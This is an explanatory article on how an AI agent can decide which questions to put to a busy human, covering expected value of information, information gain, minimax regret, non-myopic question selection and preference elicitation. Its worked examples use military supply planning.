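# Choosing which few questions an AI system should put to a busy human, with military planning as the test case

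## Why an AI system has to ration its questions

An AI system rarely starts a task with all the information it needs. It can find some of what is missing in files, but only a person can supply the rest, and the person it has to ask is usually busy. Deciding which questions are worth that person's time, and when to stop asking and act, is an old problem in statistics and economics. It has become a practical problem again with language-model agents, which are programs built around a large language model that can search files, run code and send messages on a user's behalf.

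*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a request to book a flight to London. The request leaves out the traveller's budget, preferred departure time and tolerance for layovers, and greater intelligence would not by itself tell the agent what they are. An instruction is *underspecified* when it omits something needed to choose the right action. At each turn in the paper's model, the agent either asks the traveller a question or commits to a booking. Its score is the booking's value to the traveller minus a penalty for the time and effort the traveller spent on the conversation.

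Most work on the problem involves a task, some possible actions, something unknown, and a *respondent*, the person the system can ask. The system's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the facts or preferences it does not know. An agent booking the London flight might put 70% on the traveller wanting the cheap ticket with a layover and 30% on the more expensive direct one. A *response model* is the assumed probability of each answer, given what the respondent knows or wants. If a friend says "anything is fine" nine times in ten regardless of what they want for dinner, a good response model predicts that asking will teach you very little.

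A *question budget* caps the number of questions the system may ask in a task or period, just as an office might agree to call a colleague on holiday no more than twice. The *price of attention* is a charge for each question, in the same units as the value of the decision. A traveller who would rather pay $5 extra for a ticket than read another message has set that price at $5. The *default action* is what the system does if no answer arrives in time. For example, a caterer might cook the vegetarian menu unless the host calls by Thursday.

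*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limits an agent's questions with both a penalty and a budget. The penalty is the amount of task success a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost, set for illustration at three points on a hundred-point scale. The budget is a hard cap, and an agent that reaches it must proceed without asking. The cap stops an agent with many doubts from asking twenty questions that each seem worth the penalty. The agent also needs the penalty, because the cap alone would give it no reason to save its last question for something important.

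### What the system may be missing

Suppose an AI system is drafting a plan to move supplies to a town by road. It does not know how much weight a bridge on the route can bear, whether the district governor has privately promised to keep the road open, or whether the commander would accept a day's delay to avoid a column of refugees. An engineering survey may answer the question about the bridge, but only someone who spoke to the governor would know about the promise. There may be no fact to find about the delay, because the commander may not have formed a view until the question comes up.

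The system should look for the survey before it bothers anyone, but for how long? Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a simple model. Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain the answer at all, and $\alpha$ the probability that one pass through them finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed passes, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

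If the answer has a $p = 0.6$ chance of being on file, and each pass has an $\alpha = 0.5$ chance of finding it when it is there, the first pass has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance drops to 21%, then to 14%, then to 8%, because each empty search is evidence that the answer is not on file. At some point another pass is expected to take more effort than it saves, and the system should ask a person instead.

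An AI system can also easily mistake a fact for a preference. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that finds a larger size in stock but still doesn't know whether the customer wants to exchange. So they store the customer's own words separately from anything the agent has looked up. A planning system would face the same risk with old orders. What a commander chose last month is evidence of what the commander wants now, but it is weaker evidence than it looks if the situation has changed.

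Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies the reasons Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Others were to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval (11%). Preferences therefore seem to account for a large share, though the categories do not exactly match the distinction drawn here, since some choices between approaches are technical matters that the agent could have settled itself. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, and warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

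### What a question costs, and what silence costs

Wang and colleagues assign separate penalties to the delay to a task, each search of the records, each notification sent to the person, and the time the person spends answering. Separating notification from answering matters when an agent keeps searching after it has asked. If the agent finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question and spare the person the work of replying, but it has already interrupted them.

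Recovering from an interruption often takes longer than answering the question. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on coding assistants, cites findings by Meyer and colleagues that developers take 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes when working on architecture or security. A yes-or-no question that takes ten seconds to answer can therefore take up an hour of a developer's time. If that carries over to other demanding work, the time lost depends less on the length of the question than on what the respondent was doing when it arrived.

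Lost trust is harder to measure. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites studies in which people trusted and used an assistant less when it did not behave as they expected. It is also plausible that someone who receives several pointless questions will skim the next one, even if it matters. Zhang and colleagues do penalize pointless questions more heavily. Their scoring gives a larger penalty for asking a customer to confirm the only order on the account than for proposing a replacement that only the customer can approve.

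Asking too little also causes problems. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. Some of that pushback must have been a response to plain bad work, which a question would not have prevented, so the figure is at best a loose upper bound on how much pushback better questions could prevent. Developers say they want some questions. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. The second figure fits well with the theory that even a small doubt is worth a question when the stakes are high.

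The harm done by not asking also depends on whether the respondent can repair the damage. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares asking now with acting now and being corrected afterwards. When corrections took little effort, the agent often found no advantage in asking first. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. For the rest, a wrong guess usually causes some delay and irritation.

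### From decision trees to coding agents

The theory has partly military roots. In *Decision Analysis*, a memoir of the field, Raiffa (2002) recalls working on submarine detection in the late 1940s for a project sponsored by the US Office of Naval Research. Operations researchers of the period tried to give ill-formed problems, mostly from the armed services, enough structure to be thought through systematically. In 1961 Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Raiffa taught the book's central problem as a tree with four moves: the decision maker chooses an experiment, sees the result, chooses an action, and then learns the truth. The same tree describes the London booking if the experiment is a question and the result is the answer.

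Raiffa and Schlaifer needed probabilities for events that had no track record, so they asked experts for them. Statisticians who accepted only long-run frequencies objected. The experts were also overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. Anyone who forms a belief from expert judgement faces the same problem. At Stanford, Ronald Howard independently gave his own work the same name, decision analysis. Dong and colleagues credit his 1966 paper and the 1961 book for the idea that information is worth as much as it is expected to improve the decision.

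Intelligence analysts saw the use of putting a value on information. Oldham's *A Value for Information*, which the CIA released in 1996, compares the value of knowing the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles with that of knowing the exact number of Soviet missile interceptors. Such comparisons were meant to help decide which collection systems to buy and how to use them. Those systems were expensive, but they didn't interrupt anyone's work with questions, as an AI system can.

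Researchers began to include human attention in these calculations when they designed software assistants. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each email as the user opened it, estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. Horvitz gave each choice one utility for a user who wanted the service and another for a user who did not. The best choice was the one with the highest average utility, weighted by the estimated probability.

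Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose opening the calendar scores 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if not, doing nothing scores 0.2 if the user wanted it opened and 1 if not, and asking scores 0.8 and 0.7 in the same two cases. LookOut should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 33%, act when it is above 78%, and ask in between. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted question might score 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the range for asking shrinks to 45–71%. LookOut then does nothing more often, but it also acts without asking on weaker evidence. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm to a busy user, which pushes the threshold for acting back up. Whether a system should act more or less readily when the user is busy therefore depends on how bad an unwanted action is.

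Since LookOut, the number of systems and the size of their tasks have grown. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Wang and colleagues show two such agents stopped at the same moment, waiting for the same person. One has to be told which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other whether a shopper can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), a growing number of heavy users find this kind of supervision exhausting. Harder tasks add to the load. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

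### Why military planning is a hard case

Acting first and accepting corrections later works only when mistakes are easy to correct. A developer can usually revert a bad change the same afternoon, but some military actions have no easy correction. Nobody can recall a missile that has already hit, and a convoy that takes the wrong road may not get a second try. The case for asking first is strongest for such actions, but the military setting also makes asking unusually difficult.

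Few people have the authority to answer some of the system's questions. In the supply example, a staff officer could pass on what the governor promised. But accepting a day's delay for the refugees' sake commits the force, so that decision needs the commander, and it may need a political leader if the delay would endanger a ceasefire. An officer might predict the commander's reply perfectly and still have no authority to give it. This does not quite fit the framework, because the reply is valuable partly as permission and only partly as information. Zhang and colleagues meet a mild version of the problem in customer service, where company rules require certain confirmations whatever the agent believes, and they leave those exchanges out of the question budget. It seems right to do something similar here, so that when an action needs approval in any case, the system does not have to weigh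 that request against its other questions.

Time and communications are the other difficulty. Wang and colleagues assume that the person is available with the same probability in each period, regardless of whether they were available in the last. If that probability is one half, the chance that a lone question goes unanswered for ten periods in a row is less than one in a thousand. The assumption is a poor fit for a headquarters behind a jammed link, though it may suit a manager who is in and out of meetings. When the link is jammed, silence in one hour makes silence in the next more likely, and the plan may have to go ahead without an answer. Wang and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct, which lets them study timing on its own but leaves out much of what can go wrong in a war.

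Even a well-chosen question may not get a useful answer. The answer may come too late, as when the commander rules at noon on whether to delay a convoy that left at ten. It may be wrong, as when the officer misremembers which road the governor meant. Or it may be vague, as when a political leader replies that the force should avoid unnecessary risk, which doesn't help choose between plans that are all meant to do that. If no answer comes, the outcome depends on the system's default action. When a user ignored LookOut, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and vanished from the screen, and the user could still open the calendar by hand. But if a planning system does nothing, the convoy stays parked and the town goes without supplies.

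## The expected value of information from a question

Suppose the planning system from the supply example has to choose between two roads. The short road crosses the governor's district. If the governor never promised to keep it open, the convoy will get stuck there, which the system scores as a loss of 10. The long road is open either way, but taking it needlessly wastes half a day, a loss of 4. The system estimates a 30% chance that there was no promise. One staff officer knows for certain, and the system has to decide whether the answer is worth the interruption.

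If the system acts now, its expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 on the short road and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on the long one, so it should take the long road. If it asks first and the officer answers correctly, it picks the right road and loses nothing. The answer is therefore worth 2.8. If interrupting the officer does 1 unit of harm on the same scale, the system should ask. If it does 3, perhaps because the officer is in the middle of something urgent, the system should send the convoy by the long road without asking.

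### The general formula

The expected value of information, or EVOI, is the difference between how well the system expects to do after hearing the answer and how well it expects to do if it acts now. For a question $q$ with possible answers $r$, and actions $a$ with utility $U(a)$,

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid r] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

The last term is the value of acting now, taking the best action under the current belief. To get the first term, the system updates its belief with Bayes' rule for each possible answer, as if it had heard that answer, and finds the best action under the new belief. It then averages the values of those actions, weighting each by the probability of the answer, which it calculates from its belief and the response model. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference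 Elicitation*, use the formula in this form to decide which products a shopper should compare.

The averaging matters when an answer is only a clue. Suppose the officer missed the meeting and knows only whether the governor stayed for dinner afterwards. The system estimates a 90% chance that the governor would have stayed after making the promise and a 40% chance after refusing.

| | Probability of this answer | Chance of no promise | Expected loss, short road | Expected loss, long road |
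|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | | 30% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| The governor stayed | 75% | 16% | 1.6 | 3.36 |
| The governor left | 25% | 72% | 7.2 | 1.12 |

The system should switch to the short road if the governor stayed and keep to the long one if not. This reduces its average loss from 2.8 to 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 1.12 = 1.48, so the question about dinner is worth 1.32, a little under half the value of a direct answer about the promise.

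EVOI is never negative if the belief and the response model are right. For perfect answers, *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) explains that picking the best action separately for each possible fact can't do worse on average than picking one action for all of them. When answers are less informative, the system can still ignore them and do what it would have done without asking. A question is therefore a bad idea only when the human attention it uses is worth more than its EVOI, and its net value is the EVOI minus the value of that attention. The stopping rule is to ask the question with the highest net value as long as that value is above zero, and otherwise to act.

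*Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2012) proposes a rule of this kind for film recommendations, where the system stops asking for ratings once the value of the best available question falls below a threshold set for the burden of asking. *UPLIFTMEM* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a language-model agent choosing which extra trial runs to do. With equal budgets, choosing trials by their value to the decision gave accuracy 10.6 and 13.9 percentage points higher than choosing at random, depending on the model. The experiment supports the calculation, but it used trial runs rather than people, who can tire of questions, so it leaves open how much weight to give the demands on a person's attention.

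### Two plans and one doubt

Many planning questions come down to whether to keep a default plan or switch to an alternative. Let $p$ be the probability that the default plan is wrong, $L_1$ the loss from following it in that case, and $L_0$ the loss from switching when the default was right. A perfect answer is then worth

$$\min\bigl(p\,L_1,\; (1-p)\,L_0\bigr).$$

The formula takes the minimum because a system without an answer would choose the plan with the smaller expected loss. With $p = 0.3$, $L_1 = 10$ and $L_0 = 4$, it gives the 2.8 found above. A system that had to follow the default plan whenever it got no answer would gain 3 from the answer instead, because the default plan has the higher expected loss.

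The value is highest when the two plans are equally good, which happens at $p = L_0/(L_0 + L_1)$, or about 29% for the convoy. At 50% the same answer is worth only 2, even though the system is more uncertain, because the long road is clearly the better choice. At 5% it is worth 0.5.

The formula also shows that the answer can never be worth more than $L_0$. If a stuck convoy meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the question would still be worth 2.8, since the system would take the long road anyway and an answer could save at most the detour. A severe risk does not by itself justify interrupting the human when the system can avoid it with little loss.

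If no answer would change the action, the question is worth nothing, however uncertain the system is. Suppose the system cannot predict which of eight relief agencies will unload the trucks, but would choose the same road for all eight. Asking would remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the decision. A question about something relevant to the choice can also have no value. If a driver's rumour would move the chance of no promise from 30% to either 29% or 35%, the long road remains the better choice in both cases, so the rumour has no value for this decision.

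### Why reducing uncertainty is a different goal

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the possible facts, and score a question by

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(\text{belief}) - \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, H(\text{belief after } r).$$

By this measure, the question about the eight agencies is worth 3 bits and the question about the governor's promise is worth 0.88, so a system that maximized information gain would ask about the agencies first. Vendrov and colleagues note that often only a small part of the available information is relevant to the decision. They concede that information gain is often easier to compute, which probably explains much of its appeal.

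Boutilier and colleagues compared EVOI with an entropy rule on a dataset of 1,003 films and 5,831 users. They measured how much lower the user rated the recommended film than the best film the system could have recommended. Questions chosen by EVOI reduced that gap significantly more than random questions, particularly when the system had few of the user's ratings. The entropy rule did about as well as random choice. This is weaker evidence against information gain than it looks, because the rule picked the films on which other users' ratings varied most, which is a crude measure of how much an answer would reduce the system's uncertainty about this user.

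EVOI and information gain sometimes agree. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) treats both as rewards that depend on the system's belief after the answer. If the system's only job is to report probabilities, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, its best expected score is minus the entropy, so EVOI equals information gain. The two also rank questions alike when each question fully settles a separate yes-or-no doubt and every mistake is equally harmful, since both then favour doubts closest to 50%. Liang and colleagues prove a similar result for a single choice between two options with normally distributed beliefs. Across several choices the rankings can differ, because information gain does not reflect how close each choice is or how much depends on it.

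### When there are no probabilities to trust

Both measures need probabilities, and sometimes nobody has any worth using. Minimax regret does without them. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define it in three steps. Let $\mathbf{U}$ be the set of all utility functions $u$ that fit the respondent's answers so far. The regret of choosing $x$ instead of $x'$, the maximum regret of $x$, and the minimax regret are

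$$R(x, x') = \max_{u \in \mathbf{U}}\,[u(x') - u(x)], \qquad MR(x) = \max_{x'} R(x, x'), \qquad MMR = \min_x MR(x).$$

For each plan, the system works out the most it could lose compared with the best plan available, then chooses the plan with the smallest such loss. The same method works when the unknown is a fact. The convoy could lose as much as 10 by taking the short road and as much as 4 by taking the long road, so the system chooses the long road. A perfect answer would reduce this worst-case loss from 4 to 0, so it is worth 4 by this measure.

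The weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores $p$. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes maximum regret as the loss a decision maker would suffer if an adversary could choose the utility function, and an adversary has no reason to choose a likely one. Even if the chance of a missing promise were one in a thousand, a planner using minimax regret would still send the convoy the long way. The average loss would be almost 4 per trip, against 0.01 for the short road.

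*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) averages the regret between each pair of plans over the system's belief, and uses the worst case only to choose the rival plan. For the convoy, this again gives 2.8. The method again requires probabilities, so it is more useful for a system with a partly trusted belief than for one with no belief.

Minimax regret is still a good guide to which questions to skip. In the experiments in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), questions chosen to reduce regret led to a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 queries, fewer than one per unknown parameter. Much of the uncertainty about the user's preferences remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy. Proving that the policy was near-optimal took further queries, which a busy respondent might reasonably refuse to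 answer.

### Questions that are only useful together

So far we have valued each question as if the system would act right after getting the answer. Choosing every question this way is called myopic selection, and it can miss questions that are valuable only when asked together.

Suppose the short road works only if the governor keeps it open and engineers have cleared it of mines. The system gives each condition an independent 50% chance, and the losses are as before. The short road then has a 25% chance of working, and the long road is clearly better. If the system learns that the governor will keep the road open, the chance rises to 50%, but the long road is still better, with an expected loss of 2 against 5. If it learns that the governor will not, the short road cannot work. The question about the governor is therefore worth nothing alone, and by symmetry the same is true of the question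 about the mines, so myopic selection would ask neither. But the two answers together are worth 1, because a quarter of the time they save the convoy a needless detour. If each question adds a loss of 0.3, the system could ask one and follow up only after a yes, for an average added loss of 0.45 and a net gain of 0.55.

Boutilier and colleagues warn about pairs like this. Krause and Guestrin's explanation is that a decision maker may need several observations to be convinced to change course. Liang and colleagues give a purer example, in which one observation reveals the sum of two unknown numbers and another reveals only the second number. On its own, the second number gives no information about the first, but a system that also has the sum can subtract to find the first number exactly.

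Rewording the question sometimes solves the problem. *Average-Case Active Learning with Costs* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2009) allows a combination of simpler questions to count as one question with its own cost. Asking whether the road is both open and clear of mines takes one message, and myopic selection correctly values it at 1. This works only if one respondent knows both facts and the system considers the combined question. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of simple questions.

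The more general remedy is to plan ahead over whole sequences of questions and answers. With 20 yes-or-no questions and a budget of three, there are 54,720 such sequences, which a computer can easily handle if each is quick to evaluate. With a budget of ten, there are nearly 700 trillion. Treating different orders of the same questions as equivalent reduces the number, but it still grows exponentially.

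Krause and Guestrin proved that choosing the set of questions most valuable to a decision belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe to be significantly harder than NP-complete ones. This holds even for networks of facts simple enough for the system to update its belief quickly. Even computing the value of one given set can be intractable. Krause and Guestrin found an efficient exact method for facts that form a chain, where each fact depends directly only on its neighbours, such as hourly temperatures in a room.

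On the temperature data, the exact method reduced uncertainty by several percent more than myopic selection when the number of readings was small. In a task of asking experts about DNA sequences, it made 25% fewer classification errors than myopic selection after six questions. *Project Hermes* (2026), which describes a system that checks the predictions of health wearables, reports that myopic selection got 94% of the information gain of planning three steps ahead, in one or two seconds instead of more than 30. That test used synthetic data and measured information gain, so it is weak evidence about pairs of questions like the governor and the mines. When the system can ask only two or three questions from a short list, planning ahead is probably worth the extra half-minute.

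### When greedy selection comes with a guarantee

A greedy system picks the best next question, hears the answer, updates its belief and picks again. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, found conditions under which this simple method is provably good. Let $\Delta(q \mid \psi)$ be the expected benefit of question $q$ after the answers $\psi$. The conditions are that the benefit is never negative, and that it never grows as more answers come in:

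$$\Delta(q \mid \psi) \;\ge\; \Delta(q \mid \psi') \quad \text{whenever } \psi' \text{ includes all the answers in } \psi.$$

The second condition is adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. If both conditions hold, the greedy method with $k$ questions achieves on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best strategy with $k$ questions achieves.

EVOI does not generally meet the second condition, diminishing returns. In the mines example, the value of asking about the mines rises from 0 to 2 once the system learns that the governor will keep the road open. The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't apply. Golovin and Krause show that without diminishing returns, for some problems no fast method can even roughly approximate the best strategy.

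Other measures have better guarantees. The total probability of the possibilities that the answers have ruled out is adaptive submodular. For information gain, *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives a method with formal guarantees for choosing a set of observations. So a system designer has to choose between the expected value of information, which measures how much the answers would improve the decision, and measures that come with guarantees.

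Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, group the possible facts by which decisions would succeed, and stop asking questions once one decision would succeed under every remaining possibility. For instance, a robot hand needs only a close enough estimate of a button's position to press it. Their method adds up the weight of the combinations of possibilities that no single decision could cover, and chooses the question expected to remove the most weight. The weight removed is an adaptive submodular score, so the 63% guarantee applies to it, but a high score is only a proxy for a good decision.

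The guarantees on how many questions a greedy system needs to finish a task are looser. Guillory and Bilmes consider a system that always gets correct answers and keeps asking until it has identified the truth exactly. If it chooses questions by how much probability they rule out per unit of cost, its expected cost is at most $12 \ln(1/p_{\min})$ times the lowest possible, where $p_{\min}$ is the prior probability of the least likely possibility. If that probability is 1%, the bound allows about 55 times the lowest possible expected cost.

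For the broader problem of reaching a target score $Q$ under adaptive submodularity, Golovin and Krause claimed that greedy selection costs at most $(1 + \ln Q)^2$ times the optimum. Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, disproved this with a small example. Their target is $Q = 1$, so greedy selection would be optimal if the claimed bound held. Instead, it starts with a test that overlaps with two others and costs 15% more than the best strategy. A computer search found a case where it costs 30% more. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, had already proved a bound of $4(1 + \ln Q)$, which still holds. Javdani and colleagues based their cost bound on an earlier version of the faulty result, but *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) gives a later bound for their problem.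 None of this affects the 63% guarantee for a fixed number of questions.

### What if the numbers are guesses?

One objection is that someone has to supply the probabilities and losses, and in a new situation they will be guesses. If the 30%, the 10 and the 4 all came from a tired analyst or a language model, a commander may see little reason to care that a question is worth 2.8.

The usual way to deal with guessed inputs is sensitivity analysis, which means changing them within plausible limits and seeing whether the advice changes. Suppose the chance of no promise could be 20% to 40%, the loss from a stuck convoy 5 to 20, and the loss from a needless detour 2 to 8. The value of a perfect answer then ranges from 1 to about 5.7. If the loss from interrupting the human is 0.5, the system should ask no matter which values in these ranges are correct, and if it is 6, the system should never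 ask. The guesses affect the decision only when that loss is between 1 and about 5.7. The limits are guesses too, and Raiffa's experience with overconfident experts suggests making them wider than feels natural.

Ranking questions takes less precision than valuing them. If the analyst has doubled every loss by mistake, the ranking by EVOI stays the same, but some questions may wrongly seem worth the human's attention. Golovin and Krause show that if errors in the prior distort the estimated benefits by a factor of at most $\alpha$, greedy selection still achieves at least $1 - e^{-1/\alpha}$ of the optimum, which is 39% for a factor of two. But this again requires adaptive submodularity, and they describe robustness to wrong priors as an open problem.

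When the advice depends on a number that nobody knows, sensitivity analysis identifies the number but can't settle the advice. If the decision to call the officer depends on whether half a day's delay counts as a loss of 2 or 8, the system may do better to ask the commander how much the delay matters, especially if the answer will also settle choices about other convoys.

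## Questions that reveal preferences

Few commanders could say offhand whether to score half a day's delay as a loss of 2 or of 8. Most people find it easier to choose between two concrete plans, and a system can roughly estimate the scores from a few such choices. In active preference learning, the system represents the respondent's preferences as unknown weights, asks the respondent to choose between options, updates its estimate of the weights, and uses that estimate to pick the next question.

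Suppose a political leader must choose between two plans for sending supply ships to a besieged port. The planning system estimates that plan A will take 10 days, with an expected 2 ships damaged, and that plan B will take 20 days, with an expected 1 ship damaged. It cannot estimate how many days of delay the leader would accept to spare one ship from damage, and it assigns equal probability to 2, 5 and 15 days. If $w$ is the true number, plan A is equivalent to a delay of $10 + 2w$ days with no damage, and plan B to a delay of $20 + w$ days.

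| Days of delay one ship is worth | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 22 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 15 | 40 | 35 |
| Average | 24.67 | 27.33 |

Without asking, the system should choose plan A, at an average cost of 24.67 days.

### From a choice to a belief

To learn from a choice, the system needs a response model. Most of the literature uses the logistic one, in which a respondent with weights $w$ picks option $x_i$ from a set with probability

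$$P(x_i \mid w) = \frac{e^{\gamma u(x_i; w)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma u(x_j; w)}}.$$

Here $u(x; w)$ is the option's utility, which for the ships is minus its cost in days, and $\gamma$ sets how reliably the respondent picks the better option. When two options differ by $1/\gamma$, the respondent picks the worse one about 27% of the time. When they differ by $5/\gamma$, this happens less than 1% of the time. After the choice, the system updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

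$$P(w \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid w)\,P(w).$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and the system asks the leader to choose between plans A and B. A leader who values a ship at 15 days would pick B 92% of the time, compared with 8% for one who values it at 5 days and 2% for one who values it at 2 days. If the leader picks B, the probability that they value a ship at 15 days rises from 33% to 91%, and the system should switch to plan B.

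### Two questions with the same number of bits

We assume for now that the leader answers without error. The system could ask whether sparing a ship is worth more than 10 days' delay, which separates the 15-day figure from the other two, or whether it is worth more than 3 days' delay, which separates the 2-day figure from the rest. Each question splits the three possibilities into a group of one and a group of two, so each has an information gain of 0.918 bits.

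The 10-day question is worth 1.67 days, because a third of the time the leader says yes and the system switches to plan B, which lowers the total from 40 days to 35. The 3-day question is worth nothing. If the leader says no, plan A is clearly better. If the leader says yes, the figure is equally likely to be 5 or 15, and both plans average 30 days, so the system gains nothing by switching. Both questions are about the same preference, which matters to the decision, but only the 10-day question is about the part of the range where the better plan changes.

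### Volume removal and information gain

Researchers in robotics have often chosen comparisons by volume removal, which means picking the question whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the belief. An answer $r$ with probability $P(r)$ eliminates the other $1 - P(r)$, so the expected amount is

$$\sum_r P(r)\,\bigl(1 - P(r)\bigr) = 1 - \sum_r P(r)^2.$$

With error-free answers, volume removal gives "plan A or plan B?" a score of 0.44 and "plan A or plan A?" a score of 0.5, because the leader can only answer the second question at random. Either answer halves the probability of every possible weight, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one restores their original values. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with identical options always achieves the highest possible score. They explain that volume removal has worked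 in practice only because the computer's search tends to stop at some other question that scores higher than similar ones.

Even then, the options can be too similar for most people to tell apart. If the right speed for a household robot to fetch a plate could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal may lead the robot to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would cut the range in half, but few users could give one.

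Information gain avoids this problem. It is equal to the system's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the respondent's weights:

$$\mathrm{IG} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\bigr].$$

The last term is large when respondents would hesitate regardless of their weights, so the rule favours questions that people can answer confidently. For two identical plans, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. For plans A and B with $\gamma = 0.5$, the terms are 0.92 and 0.30, so the gain is 0.62 bits.

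Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules, information gain and volume removal, on 15 people using simulations of a car and an object-tossing robot, and on 12 people using a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order. In all three settings, people found the information-gain questions easier. In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same pattern from a study with the same design. Volume removal is a weak baseline, though. With simulated users, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions.

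Bıyık and colleagues also use the same stopping rule as for EVOI, but they measure each question's value and cost in bits. They prove that the rule picks the best time to stop, because in their setting one answer never makes another more informative. EVOI has no such guarantee, as the governor and the mines showed. But to use their rule, someone has to decide how many bits one minute of a minister's time is worth. EVOI needs only the number of days of delay that minute is worth, which seems easier to decide.

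A system that favours answerable questions can also still ask useless ones. It could ask the leader whether sparing ten ships would be worth 35 days' delay. Like the 3-day question, this separates the 2-day figure from the rest, but the stakes are so high that the logistic model predicts almost no errors. The question scores 0.91 bits, well above the 0.62 for "plan A or plan B?", but has no value for the decision.

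### The best plans to offer make the best question

Choosing a comparison by calculating EVOI directly takes a lot of work, because the system has to find the best plan after every possible answer to every possible question. Viappiani and Boutilier found a shortcut, first published in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010) and extended in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020). The system can look for the best set of $k$ options to offer, meaning the set from which the respondent's own pick would have the highest expected utility. If the respondent makes no errors, that set also has the highest EVOI as a question among all sets of $k$ options.

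The proof starts with any question and the plan the system would choose after each possible answer. If the system instead shows those plans to a respondent who makes no errors, the respondent will pick the best one, which is at least as good as the plan the system would have inferred from the original answer. Therefore, no question can beat asking such a respondent to choose from the best set of plans.

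For the ships, the system should therefore ask "plan A or plan B?" It does not need to pose an imaginary trade involving ten ships, and so avoids the hypothetical options that behavioural researchers often criticise. For a single decision, this just hands the choice back to the leader, and the weights add nothing. They become useful when the same trade-off comes up again. If the leader picks plan B, the system can use that answer to choose routes for later convoys without asking each time.

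The result also holds if the respondent picks each wrong option with the same small probability, provided the system may offer fewer than $k$ options. Under the logistic model it holds only approximately. The best pair to offer can be worth up to $0.279/\gamma$ less than the best question, or 0.56 days for a leader with $\gamma = 0.5$. That is large compared with the 1.37 days that asking "plan A or plan B?" is worth to the system under the same model.

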